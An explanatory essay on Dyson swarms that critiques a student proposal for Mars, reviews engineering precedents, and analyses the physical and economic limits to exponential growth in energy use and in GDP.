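### A smaller proposal for Mars

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, which Jack Smith wrote as an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, favours Mars over Mercury. Entering orbit at Mars takes a velocity change of 2.83 kilometres per second, compared with 12.58 at Mercury. The surface of Mars never gets hotter than about 20 °C, while Mercury's reaches 449 °C by day.

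Smith proposes 5.5 billion mirrors in orbit around Mars, each 20 metres across. They would reflect sunlight to power stations on the ground, which would beam the energy to satellites near Earth. The system is meant to supply 18.5 terawatts, the world's energy use in 2019. Each mirror satellite weighs 290 kilograms and takes 10^12 joules to make, and an electromagnetic launcher sends one up every five seconds.

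With a single launcher, the swarm does not reach its target within 125 years, however much power goes back into construction. Smith therefore adds one launcher a year. The swarm then reaches the target in 47 years if 90% of the power goes back into construction, or 83 years if 50% does. He allows about four more years to set up the first equipment.

Because Smith adds a fixed number of new launchers each year, the total number of satellites launched grows only with the square of time, not exponentially as Smith describes it. Launching 5.5 billion satellites on that schedule takes 42 years even with unlimited energy, so launch capacity accounts for most of the 47 years. Unlike the Mercury model, Smith's model is little help in estimating how fast a swarm could grow by reinvesting its output.

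Several of the numbers are also wrong or misleading:

- The abstract gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74–2.77% of the Sun's output. That is the share of the light striking the mirrors that reaches Earth as power. The mirrors themselves catch about two trillionths of the Sun's light.
- The satellites orbit 55 kilometres above Mars, well inside its atmosphere. Drag would bring such large, light mirrors down before they completed one orbit.
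- The mirrors are supposedly 5 centimetres thick, which would give each a mass of about 90 tonnes. The stated 89 kilograms corresponds to 0.05 millimetres.
- The satellites spend half of each orbit in darkness, but the calculation of their number assumes constant sunlight.
- Smith puts Mars at 1.88 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which is the length of its year in Earth years. The true ratio is 1.52, so the sunlight is about 50% stronger than he assumes.

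A higher orbit would solve the drag problem but spread the reflected light over a larger area. The proposal is best read as a sketch of a large power station.

### What engineers have demonstrated

Many of the components exist. Solar cells have powered spacecraft for decades, and NASA's MESSENGER probe orbited Mercury from 2011 to 2015. Smith cites a Stirling engine (which turns heat into motion) that ran for 14 years without maintenance, and a field of mirrors in California that covers more area than one of his ground stations would need.

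Nobody has landed a spacecraft on Mercury, smelted metal on another planet, launched a payload into space with a mass driver or beamed useful power between planets. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could already set up a small mining operation on Mercury, at great cost, because they see no fundamental technological barrier. Their model requires a fully automated operation that also builds its own replacements and extensions.

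The nearest precedents for a self-replicating factory on Mercury are designs on paper. In 1980, NASA published a design for a self-replicating lunar factory, and the engineer Robert Freitas designed an interstellar probe that would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. A factory on Mercury would not need that fuel, but the probe shows that even a detailed plan can have a doubling time much longer than months.

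Launching would be the hardest step to scale up. At the model's final pace, each square metre of Mercury's present surface would have to send up about 65 kilograms of material every second. One of Smith's launchers, with a track 10 kilometres long, handles 58 kilograms per second. Lighter collectors would greatly reduce the launch load, as they would the heat load. The leftover half of Mercury would also be a problem, since it has more than twice the mass of the Moon. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, expect the collisions, upkeep and eventual dismantling of large swarms to produce debris of every size down to dust. Builders who also launched the unusable rock would have to keep it out of the collectors' way.

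## Why exponential growth in energy use ends when the swarm is complete

A complete swarm would be about 44 doublings beyond present energy use. The argument that exponential growth cannot last much longer after that has three premises:

1. The Sun's output is constant on human timescales.
2. Every other source of energy in the solar system is a finite stock.
3. Nobody can reach other stars faster than light.

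If these claims are true, energy use cannot keep growing by a constant percentage each year. Faster growth has to stop sooner. A swarm that doubled every year would have to stop doubling almost at once, whereas growth of 2.3% a year could in principle continue for centuries on stored fuel or the light of other stars.

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner made most of this argument while trying to show that space travel could not solve overpopulation. Western energy use was then growing by 7% a year, and he calculated that at that rate a Dyson shell would postpone an energy shortage by only 450 years. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018), Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated his calculations with a growth rate of 2.6%, the average since 1850, and found that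 energy use would match a star's output in the year 3140.

### The Sun's output is constant

A complete swarm captures all of the Sun's output, which rises by only about 1% every 100 million years. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year rises by that much in about five months. In the first year after the swarm was complete, growth at that rate would require another 9 × 10^24 watts, over 400 billion times what humanity uses now. Nested shells could reuse waste heat, but even the ideal set of five described earlier would do work at only 3.56 times the solar luminosity, enough for 55 years of growth at 2.3%.

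One might object that growth would slow down gradually instead of running into a wall. It probably would, and the standard description of such a slowdown is the logistic curve. If P is the power captured, Pₘ is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate, then

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/Pₘ)

While P is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When P reaches half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of r, and at 90% of the ceiling it is a tenth of r. The solution is

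P(t) = Pₘ / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the time at which P reaches half of Pₘ.

People often choose this curve just because it has a convenient shape, but for a swarm it follows from the way collectors shade one another. A randomly arranged swarm catches a share f = 1 − e^(−τ) of the Sun's light, where τ is the relative collector area defined earlier. Suppose that the swarm spends all its output on new collectors, and that an unshaded collector repays its energy in a time T. Then τ grows at a rate of f/T. Each new collector adds only a fraction 1 − f of its unshaded output, so

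df/dt = f(1 − f) / T

This is the logistic equation with r = 1/T. It leaves out construction delays and the replacement of old collectors.

Shading also lengthens the time the next collector takes to return the energy used to build it, from T to T/(1 − f). This is twice T when the swarm is half complete and ten times T at 90%. If T is one year and a collector lasts 30 years, a new collector stops returning that energy within its lifetime once the swarm catches about 97% of the light. Better-arranged orbits would reduce the shading and postpone the slowdown, but the swarm still could not capture more than the star's total output.

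The table compares two swarms that start at the same growth rate. One doubles every year until it is complete, and the other follows the logistic curve. Year 0 is the year in which steady doubling completes the swarm.

| Year | Light caught, steady doubling | Light caught, logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| −7 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| −5 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| −3 | 12.5% | 11% |
| −1 | 50% | 33% |
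| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| +3 | impossible | 89% |
| +7 | impossible | 99% |

Seven years before steady annual doubling ends, the swarm captures less than 1% of the Sun's light. Its growth up to then is almost identical to unlimited exponential growth, so no one could tell from the growth record that the limit was near. The builders could still predict the date, because astronomers know the Sun's output accurately, but an economy built around annual doubling would have only a few years to adjust. At 2.3% growth a year, going from 1% of the Sun's output to all of it would take about 200 years.

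Past growth in energy use does not show where the ceiling lies. Mullan and Haqq-Misra chose an illustrative ceiling of 6.3 × 10^13 watts, about three times present energy use, and found that a logistic curve that levels off there fits the historical record adequately. The record is therefore compatible with growth that ends in less than two doublings or continues for 44.

Von Hoerner's population forecast shows how a long trend can break without reaching any physical limit. For 2,000 years, the growth rate of the world's population had risen with the population, and he extrapolated this pattern to predict an infinite population in 2026. By 2018 the forecast implied about 25 billion people, but the actual population was 7.5 billion because birth rates had fallen for social and economic reasons. The Sun's fixed output limits how much energy a swarm can capture, but growth may end long before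 reaching that limit.

### Other energy sources in the solar system run out

Fusion reactors could add to the power of a complete swarm. Their fuel is a stock, however, and exponential growth uses up a stock surprisingly quickly. If power starts at P₀ and grows at a rate r, the total energy used after a time t is P₀(e^(rt) − 1)/r. Setting this equal to the energy E in the stock gives the time it lasts:

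t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rE/P₀)

A much larger stock adds little time because E appears inside a logarithm. The table starts when energy use equals the Sun's output and assumes the stock supplies all power from then on.

| Stock | Energy (joules) | Years at constant power | Years at 2.3% growth | Years, doubling annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen in Earth's oceans, fused | 9 × 10^34 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
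| Hydrogen in Jupiter, fused | 9 × 10^41 | 75 million | 620 | 26 |
| Hydrogen in the Sun, fused | 9 × 10^44 | 75 billion | 920 | 36 |
| Whole mass of the Sun, turned into energy | 1.8 × 10^47 | 15 trillion | 1,150 | 43 |

The hydrogen in the oceans could match the Sun's output for only eight years. Von Hoerner remarked that it "looks like an unlimited supply of energy", and at today's rate of energy use it practically is.

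Fusing Jupiter's hydrogen could match the Sun's output for some 75 million years, or supply a thousand times that output for 75,000 years. A civilization could therefore exceed the Sun's output for longer than recorded history. But if its power use grew by 2.3% a year from the Sun's output, it would exhaust Jupiter's hydrogen in about 620 years. The last row of the table, which converts the Sun's entire mass to energy, is an upper limit on all the fuel in the solar system, because the Sun contains more than 99% of the system's mass and no process can release more energy than the full conversion of mass. Even that would support 2.3% growth for only about 1,150 years.

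A civilization could use more than the Sun's output by extracting hydrogen from the Sun and fusing it in reactors, which could work much faster than the Sun's core does. Lifting a kilogram of material out of the Sun's gravity takes about 1.9 × 10^11 joules, and fusing the hydrogen in that kilogram would release over 2,000 times as much. However, nobody has a practical design for the equipment.

Gas that spirals into a rapidly spinning black hole can release up to about 40% of its mass as energy, compared with 0.7% for hydrogen fusion. That is almost 60 times as much energy per kilogram, or nearly six doublings, which 2.3% annual growth would use up in about 180 years. Both methods raise the power available, but their fuel is still finite.

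Any such system would also have to get rid of its heat. A sphere that radiated a thousand times the Sun's output at 300 kelvin would need a radius about 54 times Earth's distance from the Sun, well beyond the orbit of Neptune. At 1,000 kelvin the radius would shrink to about five times Earth's distance, but the hotter machinery would be less efficient.

Recycling energy cannot sustain exponential growth forever. Although energy is never destroyed, each use turns some of it into heat that can do less work, which increases entropy. The total entropy that a given amount of matter can reach is limited. For the mass of the Sun, the limit is the entropy of a black hole, about 10^77 in units of Boltzmann's constant. Present human energy use, released as heat at 300 kelvin, adds about 1.5 × 10^41 of these units a year. If that rate grew by 2.3% a year, total entropy would reach this limit in about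 3,400 years.

### Other stars are too far apart

The most natural way around the limit is to build swarms around other stars. In *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones calls full use of the Sun a "hard limit" but argues that expansion into the galaxy "would allow continuing exponential growth". He also points out that a civilization used to living in a swarm would not need Earth-like planets, so it could settle around almost any star.

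Spreading to other stars would be too slow to sustain familiar growth rates. Jones estimates that filling the galaxy would take between 1 and 15 million years. Going from one star to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings, so even the faster estimate allows only one doubling every 27,000 years. At 1.1% a year, the slowest growth rate Jones considers, demand would grow from the output of one Sun to that of 100 billion in 2,300 years.

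The speed of light sets a general limit on this kind of growth. Suppose that ships leave the Sun in every direction at time zero. After a time t, even ships travelling at the speed of light have reached only the stars within a distance ct. If starlight is spread evenly through space, with u watts produced in each unit of volume, the power within reach is at most

P(t) = (4/3)πu(ct)³

This grows as the cube of time, so its growth rate is

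(dP/dt) / P = 3/t

The growth rate is 3% a year after a century, falls below 2.3% after about 130 years, and is 0.3% after a millennium. Slower ships would reach fewer stars, but the growth rate would still be 3/t, because any constant speed cancels out of the formula. If the new swarms beamed their power back to the Sun, the beams would also take time to arrive. Only stars within half the distance could contribute by a given date, which would cut the supply to an eighth.

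Eric Drexler made the same point in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, writing that exponential growth "will outrun cubic growth as easily as it would linear" (reproduced in Foresight Institute's *The Cassandra Prophecy Population Problem*).

Von Hoerner calculated the distance at which the speed of light starts to limit growth, and credited the idea to the astronomer Frank Drake. The volume of a sphere that expands at light speed grows at a fractional rate of 3c/R, where R is its radius. A population that grows by 2% a year reaches the limit at a radius of about 150 light years. Von Hoerner calculated that such a population would fill the habitable planets within that distance in 500 years.

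He overcounted those planets because he mistook the sphere's volume in cubic parsecs, 500,000, for its number of stars (a parsec is 3.26 light years). At the density he gives, the sphere would hold about 30,000 stars and, on his other assumptions, about 1,900 habitable planets rather than the 30,000 he counted. The correction reduces the number of planets by a factor of 16 but shortens his 500 years only to about 380.

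### How long other stars could sustain growth

If light-speed ships left when the Sun's swarm was complete, the supply of starlight would begin to grow more slowly than demand after 130 years, but would still exceed it. By then, the ships would have reached about 37,000 stars, while demand would have grown only twentyfold. Growth in energy use could therefore continue until demand caught up with supply.

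The table gives estimates of how long that would take if the local density of 0.004 stars per cubic light year held everywhere, every star were equal to the Sun, and a finished swarm were operating the moment a ship arrived. Real growth would stop sooner, because most stars are much fainter than the Sun and building each swarm would take time.

| Growth in demand | Supply grows more slowly than demand after | Demand overtakes supply after |
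|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 300 years | about 1,800 years |
| 2.3% a year | 130 years | about 670 years |
| 10% a year | 30 years | about 95 years |
| Doubling annually | 4 years | less than 1 year |

Annual doubling would stop immediately once the swarm was complete, because it would require a second Sun within a year and the nearest star system is more than four light years away. Even if light-speed ships had left when the growth began, 44 years before the swarm was complete, annual doubling could continue for only about 11 years after completion.

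These times depend heavily on how fast the ships travel. Von Hoerner reports Freeman Dyson's calculation that a ship driven by hydrogen bombs could reach a thirtieth of the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed, ships that left when the swarm was complete would take 42 years to reach the nearest star. Demand growing at 2.3% a year would have increased 2.7-fold by then, so growth would have to pause for decades. Even if energy use then caught up with its original path, demand would overtake supply for good after about 230 years.

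Even expansion at the speed of light could not sustain exponential growth up to the output of the whole galaxy. Murphy's post on Do the Math uses a growth rate of a factor of ten each century. At that rate, energy use would rise from the output of one Sun to that of 100 billion in 1,100 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and in 1,100 years light from the Sun would reach only about 20 million stars, or one in 5,000. Mullan and Haqq-Misra get a similar result with 2.6% annual growth, which would require a galaxy's output by the year 4030. They call this date "not physically reasonable" because nobody could settle the galaxy in a thousand years.

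The cubic law also overestimates growth at these distances, because the galaxy is a disc. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives its thickness as about 1,000 light years. Once an expansion spreads farther than that, the number of stars within reach grows only with the square of time, and the growth rate falls to 2/t.

### The galaxies within reach

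Only a limited number of galaxies beyond the Milky Way are within reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a ship or signal sent towards a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the region we can still reach the "affectable universe", a term that *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) adopts. Many of the galaxies astronomers can see today are already outside this region.

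Armstrong and Sandberg, whose plan for Mercury was meant to power intergalactic probes, calculated how many bright galaxies the probes could reach. The number depends heavily on launch speed, because the probes coast after launch and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass.

| Launch speed | Greatest distance (billions of light years) | Galaxies within reach |
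|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4 | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

If each of the 4.1 billion galaxies contained 100 billion stars like the Sun, their total output would be 4 × 10^20 times the Sun's. At 2.3% growth, energy use would reach that level about 2,060 years, or 68 doublings, after the swarm was complete. *A Map of the Universe* gives a larger count of about 2 × 10^21 stars that radio signals sent now will eventually pass, but using that number adds only 70 years. Energy use growing at 2.3% from today's level would therefore exceed the output of every star within reach in less than 3,500 years, but getting to most of those stars would take billions of years.

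The loss from waiting is very small by comparison. Each year of delay reduces the greatest distance a light-speed signal can travel by about one light year out of roughly 15 billion. At 2.3% growth, reaching the Sun's full output would take 1,330 years, and a delay of that length would reduce the distance by less than one part in ten million.

The number of galaxies within reach could be larger than these calculations suggest, because they assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Quanta Magazine's *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker?* (2025) reports evidence that it may be weakening, which would change the long-term future of the universe. Mike Peña, writing for the University of California, puts the evidence at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which measurements researchers combine. Physicists require 5 sigma to claim a discovery, and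 many 3-sigma results have disappeared with more data.

Growth could not stay exponential even if dark energy weakened. If the acceleration of cosmic expansion faded to zero, the number of galaxies within reach could increase without limit, but in standard models it would eventually grow only in proportion to time, so its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

### What has to end and what can continue

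According to Wiley, Colin McInnes argued in 2002 that a population would collapse if it kept growing exponentially inside a "light cage", his name for the sphere at which expansion reaches light speed. For growth of 1% a year, McInnes calculated that the cage would have a radius of 300 light years and that the population would reach it in 8,000 years. Wiley recalculated it for an expansion at 5% of light speed and found a radius of 15 light years, a region with 52 stars, and a time of 7,000 years.

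McInnes's time is much longer than von Hoerner's because McInnes starts with an Earth-sized sphere whose volume grows by 1% a year. This treats the empty space between stars as if it were as useful as a planet. Von Hoerner's method of counting planets, with his error corrected, gives about 950 years at the same growth rate and is a better guide to when a shortage would begin.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) uses similar reasoning to explain why astronomers have found no alien civilizations. It suggests that fast-growing civilizations either collapse or switch to slower growth before they fill the galaxy. It cites Easter Island, where the loss of natural resources probably contributed to a large fall in population. But it accepts that a civilization could slow its growth in time to avoid collapse and still settle other stars.

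Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in the first paper of the Ĝ infrared search, give a good reply to the claim that collapse is inevitable. They argue that reaching a limit could simply slow growth, and that nobody has shown why it must destroy a civilization. They add that settlements around different stars would be largely independent. Wiley similarly argues that for overcrowding to spread outward from the centre, the central worlds would have to keep building exponentially more starships, which he finds implausible.

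A swarm has a further advantage over Easter Island, because using sunlight today does not reduce the supply tomorrow. When growth stops, a well-maintained swarm can keep producing the same power for billions of years. If a civilization had grown far beyond the Sun's output by burning Jupiter, its power would fall back to what the swarm alone could supply when the fuel ran out. The danger of a crash therefore comes mainly from growth on stored fuel.

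Power use cannot keep growing by a constant percentage forever, but cumulative energy use can keep rising. The total energy consumed during exponential growth at an annual rate r equals 1/r years of consumption at the final level, or about 43 years at 2.3% growth. In each 43-year period after completing the swarm, its owners could use as much energy as people had used in all of history before its completion. This calculation does not show whether economic value could also keep growing on constant power.

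Expansion to other stars can continue too. Under the cubic law, the power added each year increases, even though it is an ever smaller percentage of the total. Wright, Mullan and colleagues calculated that settlers could fill the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years with ships no faster than today's interplanetary probes. Each settled system would launch one ship every 10,000 years with a range of about 30 light years. Much of the spread would come from the motion of the stars, which would bring new ones within range. No settlement would have to increase its own population or energy use.

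## Whether the economy could keep growing on a fixed energy supply

A complete swarm fixes the supply of power, but economists measure output in money. Energy intensity, the energy an economy uses for each dollar of output, connects the two. The world uses about 6.5 × 10^20 joules a year and produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services, so its energy intensity is about 6.5 megajoules per dollar, or about 15 cents of output per megajoule.

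If Y is annual output, E is annual energy use and v is the value produced per unit of energy, then

Y = E × v

and the growth rate of output is approximately the growth rate of E plus the growth rate of v. Once E stops growing, all further growth has to come from v. Economists call a rise in v "decoupling", because output then grows faster than energy use.

*Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, *Nature Physics*, 2022) reports that the energy used per unit of world economic output has fallen by about 1.1% a year. Energy use grew by roughly 2% a year, so the economy grew by about 3% a year. If output per unit of energy kept rising at the same rate on a fixed energy supply, economic output would still double every 63 years.

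### Murphy's case that growth would stop

Murphy doubts that v can keep rising for long. Part of its past rise came from more efficient machines, which are approaching physical limits. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs and within a factor of three of the limit for white light. He expects most technologies to have much less than a tenfold improvement left, or fewer than 3.3 doublings.

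Further growth would have to come from activities that use few physical resources, such as counselling or trading fine art. Suppose physical activities make up half of the economy when they stop growing, and the whole economy keeps growing by 2.3% a year. Physical activities would make up 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes.

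Murphy finds this absurd, because nobody can live without these goods and their supply is limited. If they were that cheap, one person could buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that their share of the economy must eventually stop falling, and that the rest of the economy must then stop growing too. If the share starts at 50% and cannot fall below s, output can grow by a factor of 0.5/s. Murphy uses a minimum of 25%, which he admits is arbitrary, and this allows one doubling. A minimum of 1% would allow fifty-fold growth, which would take about 170 years at 2.3% a year. He expects economic growth to end well under a century after physical growth ends.

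His argument is about Earth, and it is weaker for a swarm. Ten billion people using 10,000 watts each, four times today's average, would need only about a trillionth of the power of the middle-case swarm described earlier. Unless the population grew enormously, necessities could become a tiny share of the economy while everyone still had enough, and energy would be scarce only for other uses.

### Why economists disagree

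Economists reply that value is not a physical quantity. Cato Unbound's *How Markets Create Value* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Sowell's remark that cavemen had the same natural resources as we do. People became richer by learning how to use those resources.

Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, by the economist Paul Romer, compares this knowledge to recipes. An economy that grew only by cooking more would run out of ingredients, but better recipes produce more value from the same ones. To show how many recipes remain untried, Romer counts 330 billion ways of mixing four chemical elements in simple proportions, which would take nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. He counts each mixture 24 times, once for each order of the elements, so the correct figures are about 13 billion mixtures and 37,000 years. But his count leaves out temperature, pressure and mixtures of more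 than four elements, so the true number is far larger.

A large number of possible recipes does not guarantee steady growth. Most mixtures are useless, and the best discoveries may become harder to find or bring smaller and smaller improvements.

Economists have also criticised Murphy's reasoning about prices, which he first set out in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (Do the Math, 2012), an account of a dinner conversation with an economics professor. Noah Smith, an economist who trained in physics, replied on his blog Noahpinion that air is indispensable and free, yet nobody tries to buy it all. Anyone who tried would drive up the price and probably lose money. This answers Murphy's story about one buyer well, but air is free because there is plenty for everyone. If many users competed for a swarm's output, its energy would have a price.

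The economist Robin Hanson makes a stronger objection in Overcoming Bias' *Murphy on Growth Limits*. He uses a standard formula, called Cobb–Douglas, for how the benefit people get, U, depends on energy E and everything else N:

U = E^a × N^(1−a)

In a competitive market, energy's share of income is then a constant, a, however large N becomes. If a is 10% and E is fixed, a tenfold increase in N raises U 7.9-fold, while energy's share stays at 10%. So growth need not stop even if energy's share of the economy cannot fall below some minimum.

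The result depends on how easily other things can substitute for energy. A different formula makes substitution harder:

U = 1 / (0.1/E + 0.9/N)

If E and N both start at 1, a tenfold increase in N now raises U only 5.3-fold, and energy's share of income rises from 10% to 53%. U cannot exceed ten times its starting value, however large N becomes. Murphy's conclusion therefore holds if energy is hard enough to replace, but he does not show that it is.

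Neither Hanson nor Smith believes that growth can continue forever. Hanson expects strongly diminishing returns to everything, including better designs. Smith thinks people will eventually learn to change their desires until they are satisfied with what they have. Murphy concedes at the end of the dinner story that quality of life could keep improving on a fixed energy supply, although he would call this "development" instead of growth.

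### What a swarm could compute

In the Cobb–Douglas model, N can grow without limit on a fixed energy supply. But N includes services and experiences, and any experience needs a brain or a computer to process information. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which is one part of that processing.

Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be either 0 or 1. Afterwards it has one known value. The computer has halved the number of possible states, and since total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T, that means releasing heat of at least

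kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, applied Landauer's limit to a full swarm that runs at 290 kelvin and turns 90% of the Sun's light into useful work. It could perform about 10^47 bit operations a second. They estimate that one calculation with decimal numbers takes about a thousand bit operations, so the swarm could do at most 10^44 of these calculations a second.

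Wright derives a more exact formula for the number of bit operations per second:

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/Ts)

L is the solar luminosity, T is the swarm's temperature and Ts is the temperature of the Sun's surface. The last factor is the Carnot efficiency. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into surroundings at a fixed temperature. For a 394-kelvin swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, the formula gives 1.25 × 10^47.

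Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that present-day chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude, or 20 doublings, before reaching this limit.

A colder swarm could compute more with the same power, but it would have to be much larger. To double its computing rate, a swarm would need to be about four times as far from the Sun and have sixteen times the area. In his 2020 review, Wright estimated that a swarm at Earth's distance would compute at about 1% of the rate of the coldest possible swarm. A swarm at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, would have to be about 17,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. A signal from its inner edge would take 100 days to reach the Sun.

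Reversible computing might avoid most of the energy use in computation. A reversible computer clears its intermediate results from memory by running the calculation backwards instead of erasing them, so the Landauer limit does not apply to each step. But any real machine makes errors, and Wright points out that it must still get rid of the entropy they create. If it made one error in every billion operations, it could in principle do about a billion times as many operations with the same energy as an ordinary computer at the Landauer limit.

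Reversible computers would still have a maximum speed. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) quotes physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that one kilogram of matter can perform at most 10^51 operations a second. This is 10,000 times the rate for the whole swarm at the Landauer limit, but the computation would have to use all of the kilogram's mass as energy, which no solid machine could do. A computer with the mass of Mercury could reach about 3 × 10^74 operations a second at Lloyd's limit. The swarm could remove the resulting heat only if the computer made no more than one error in about 3 × 10^27 operations.

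These figures limit how much a swarm can compute, but they don't measure how much people would value the results. A better program can produce something more valuable with the same number of operations.

### Several world economies per atom

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *This Can't Go On* that value must have a limit too. If the world economy grew by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, even using the highest estimate of its mass and assuming it is all hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

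The argument is a version of one Hanson (2009) made in *Limits to growth*. Hanson assumed that the economy would keep doubling every 15 years, as it has in recent times, for 10,000 years. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

Karnofsky's assumption that the economy could use the whole galaxy is also generous, because even light could cross only a small part of it in 8,200 years. A civilization with a single swarm would live in the solar system, which has about 10^57 atoms. At 2% annual growth, its economy would reach one present-day world economy per atom in about 6,600 years.

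One objection to a physical limit on growth is that economic value is not proportional to the number of atoms. In a 2009 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan imagined a universe with one person and a perfect virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why, if the person finds this as good as reality, we shouldn't call their standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

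Karnofsky responds to this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021). He accepts that a single experience could in principle be worth $10^85, enough to reach the required total. But a risk-neutral person who valued it that highly would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. He also imagines a year in which every second is as good as the best second of someone's life, and values each of those seconds at a full year of today's world output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, an economy growing 2% a year would reach their combined value in about 9,150 years, and would have to be 20 billion times larger after another 1,200 years.

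Hanson uses a similar test for virtual reality. If designs improved by 4% a year, they would be a billion times better after 529 years. You would be willing to trade your present design for a one in two billion chance of getting the future one, even if losing left you with a design half as good as your present one. He does not think human preferences are anything like this.

Both tests assume that people benefit in proportion to output. Economists often assume instead that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Hanson estimates that average income today is about twenty times subsistence level, or 4.3 doublings above it. Karnofsky's 8,200 years of growth would add 234 doublings, which on this assumption would improve well-being 54 times as much as the rise from subsistence to today's average. That is hard to imagine, but much less absurd than an experience worth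 dying for at odds of 1 in 10^71. Karnofsky avoids this objection by defining growth as "really real", meaning that whatever is valuable about the world's output increases by 2% each year. His argument is strong against growth in that sense but weaker against growth in GDP.

Some people object to the timescale. In Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*| 

this reaction appears as "Call me in a few thousand years". Smith makes the same complaint about Murphy, since economists' "long-term" growth usually means a few decades. They are right that the atom count tells us nothing about growth this century. It matters only for claims that growth can continue indefinitely, or that it could become much faster and still last.

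Another suggestion is to count bits instead of atoms. A commenter on Hanson's post at Overcoming Bias calculated that if all the Sun's matter could become light, its photons might store 10^97 bits. This is 10^40 times the number of atoms in the solar system, but an economy growing 2% a year would grow by that factor in about 4,650 years.

### Whether value itself is finite

*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) tries to prove that value is finite. It argues that value matters to a decision only if some physical being can represent it and compare it with alternatives. A finite region holds a finite amount of information, so it allows only finitely many outcomes and comparisons. Value must therefore be finite, even for someone who says that one thing is infinitely better than another.

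The galaxy could store an estimated 10^134 bits, so the largest number it could record in ordinary binary form is about 2^(10^134). This limit answers Caplan's claim of an infinite standard of living, but it is far too high to constrain growth, because an economy growing by 2% a year would take more than 10^135 years to grow by that factor.

Sandberg and Manheim's economic estimates are more useful. They imagine turning the whole galaxy into people, about 4 × 10^40 of them, each producing $1 million of value a year for 100,000 years. Compared with the present value of all human production, the average return is only 0.08% a year. If each person instead produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would still be only 0.3%. They conclude that in the long run the economy can't grow faster than the amount of matter within reach, which grows cubically. That follows only if the value obtainable from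 each kilogram has a ceiling low enough to limit growth, and Caplan disputes that it does.

### What real GDP measures

Growth in real GDP is not the same as growth in well-being or in physical scale. GDP is the market value of the goods and services that an economy produces for final use. To find real growth, statisticians remove the effect of price changes. Many countries, including the United States, use a chained index, in which growth each year is approximately

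g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

Here g₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good, s₁ is its share of spending, and so on. Statisticians then link the yearly growth rates.

A good can therefore become far more plentiful without adding much to real GDP, if people spend little on it. Romer paid $1,000 per million transistors for computer memory in 1985 and less than $10 in 2005. Suppose an economy spends 99% of its income on bread and 1% on transistors throughout that period, and ends up producing the same amount of bread but 100 times as many transistors. Its output has grown by 99% at 1985 prices, 1% at 2005 prices, and 4.7% according to a chained index.

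GDP also leaves out most things that people do not pay for, such as leisure and unpaid work at home. If a swarm's computers gave everyone a wonderful virtual world for free, much of the benefit would not appear in GDP. Conversely, GDP could keep rising on a fixed energy supply as long as statisticians recorded new or better services, even if they added little to people's lives.

*Which occurs first*, a forum post, describes a public bet with Professor Gabe Weil, who wagered that real GDP will increase fivefold before humanity builds a Dyson sphere. Under the post's definition, the sphere is built when human power use exceeds 17 exawatts (1.7 × 10^19 watts), about 100 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is almost a million times present use but only a 22-millionth of the Sun's output, so a swarm that met this threshold would still need 24 doublings to be complete.

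If recent trends continue, Weil will win easily. According to the post, GDP would increase fivefold in about 51 years at 3.2% a year, although that is the historical US growth rate, not the world's. Energy use would take more than 600 years to reach 17 exawatts if it kept growing at 2.2% a year, its rate in 2024. The other side can win only if power use grows extraordinarily fast and GDP does not keep pace.

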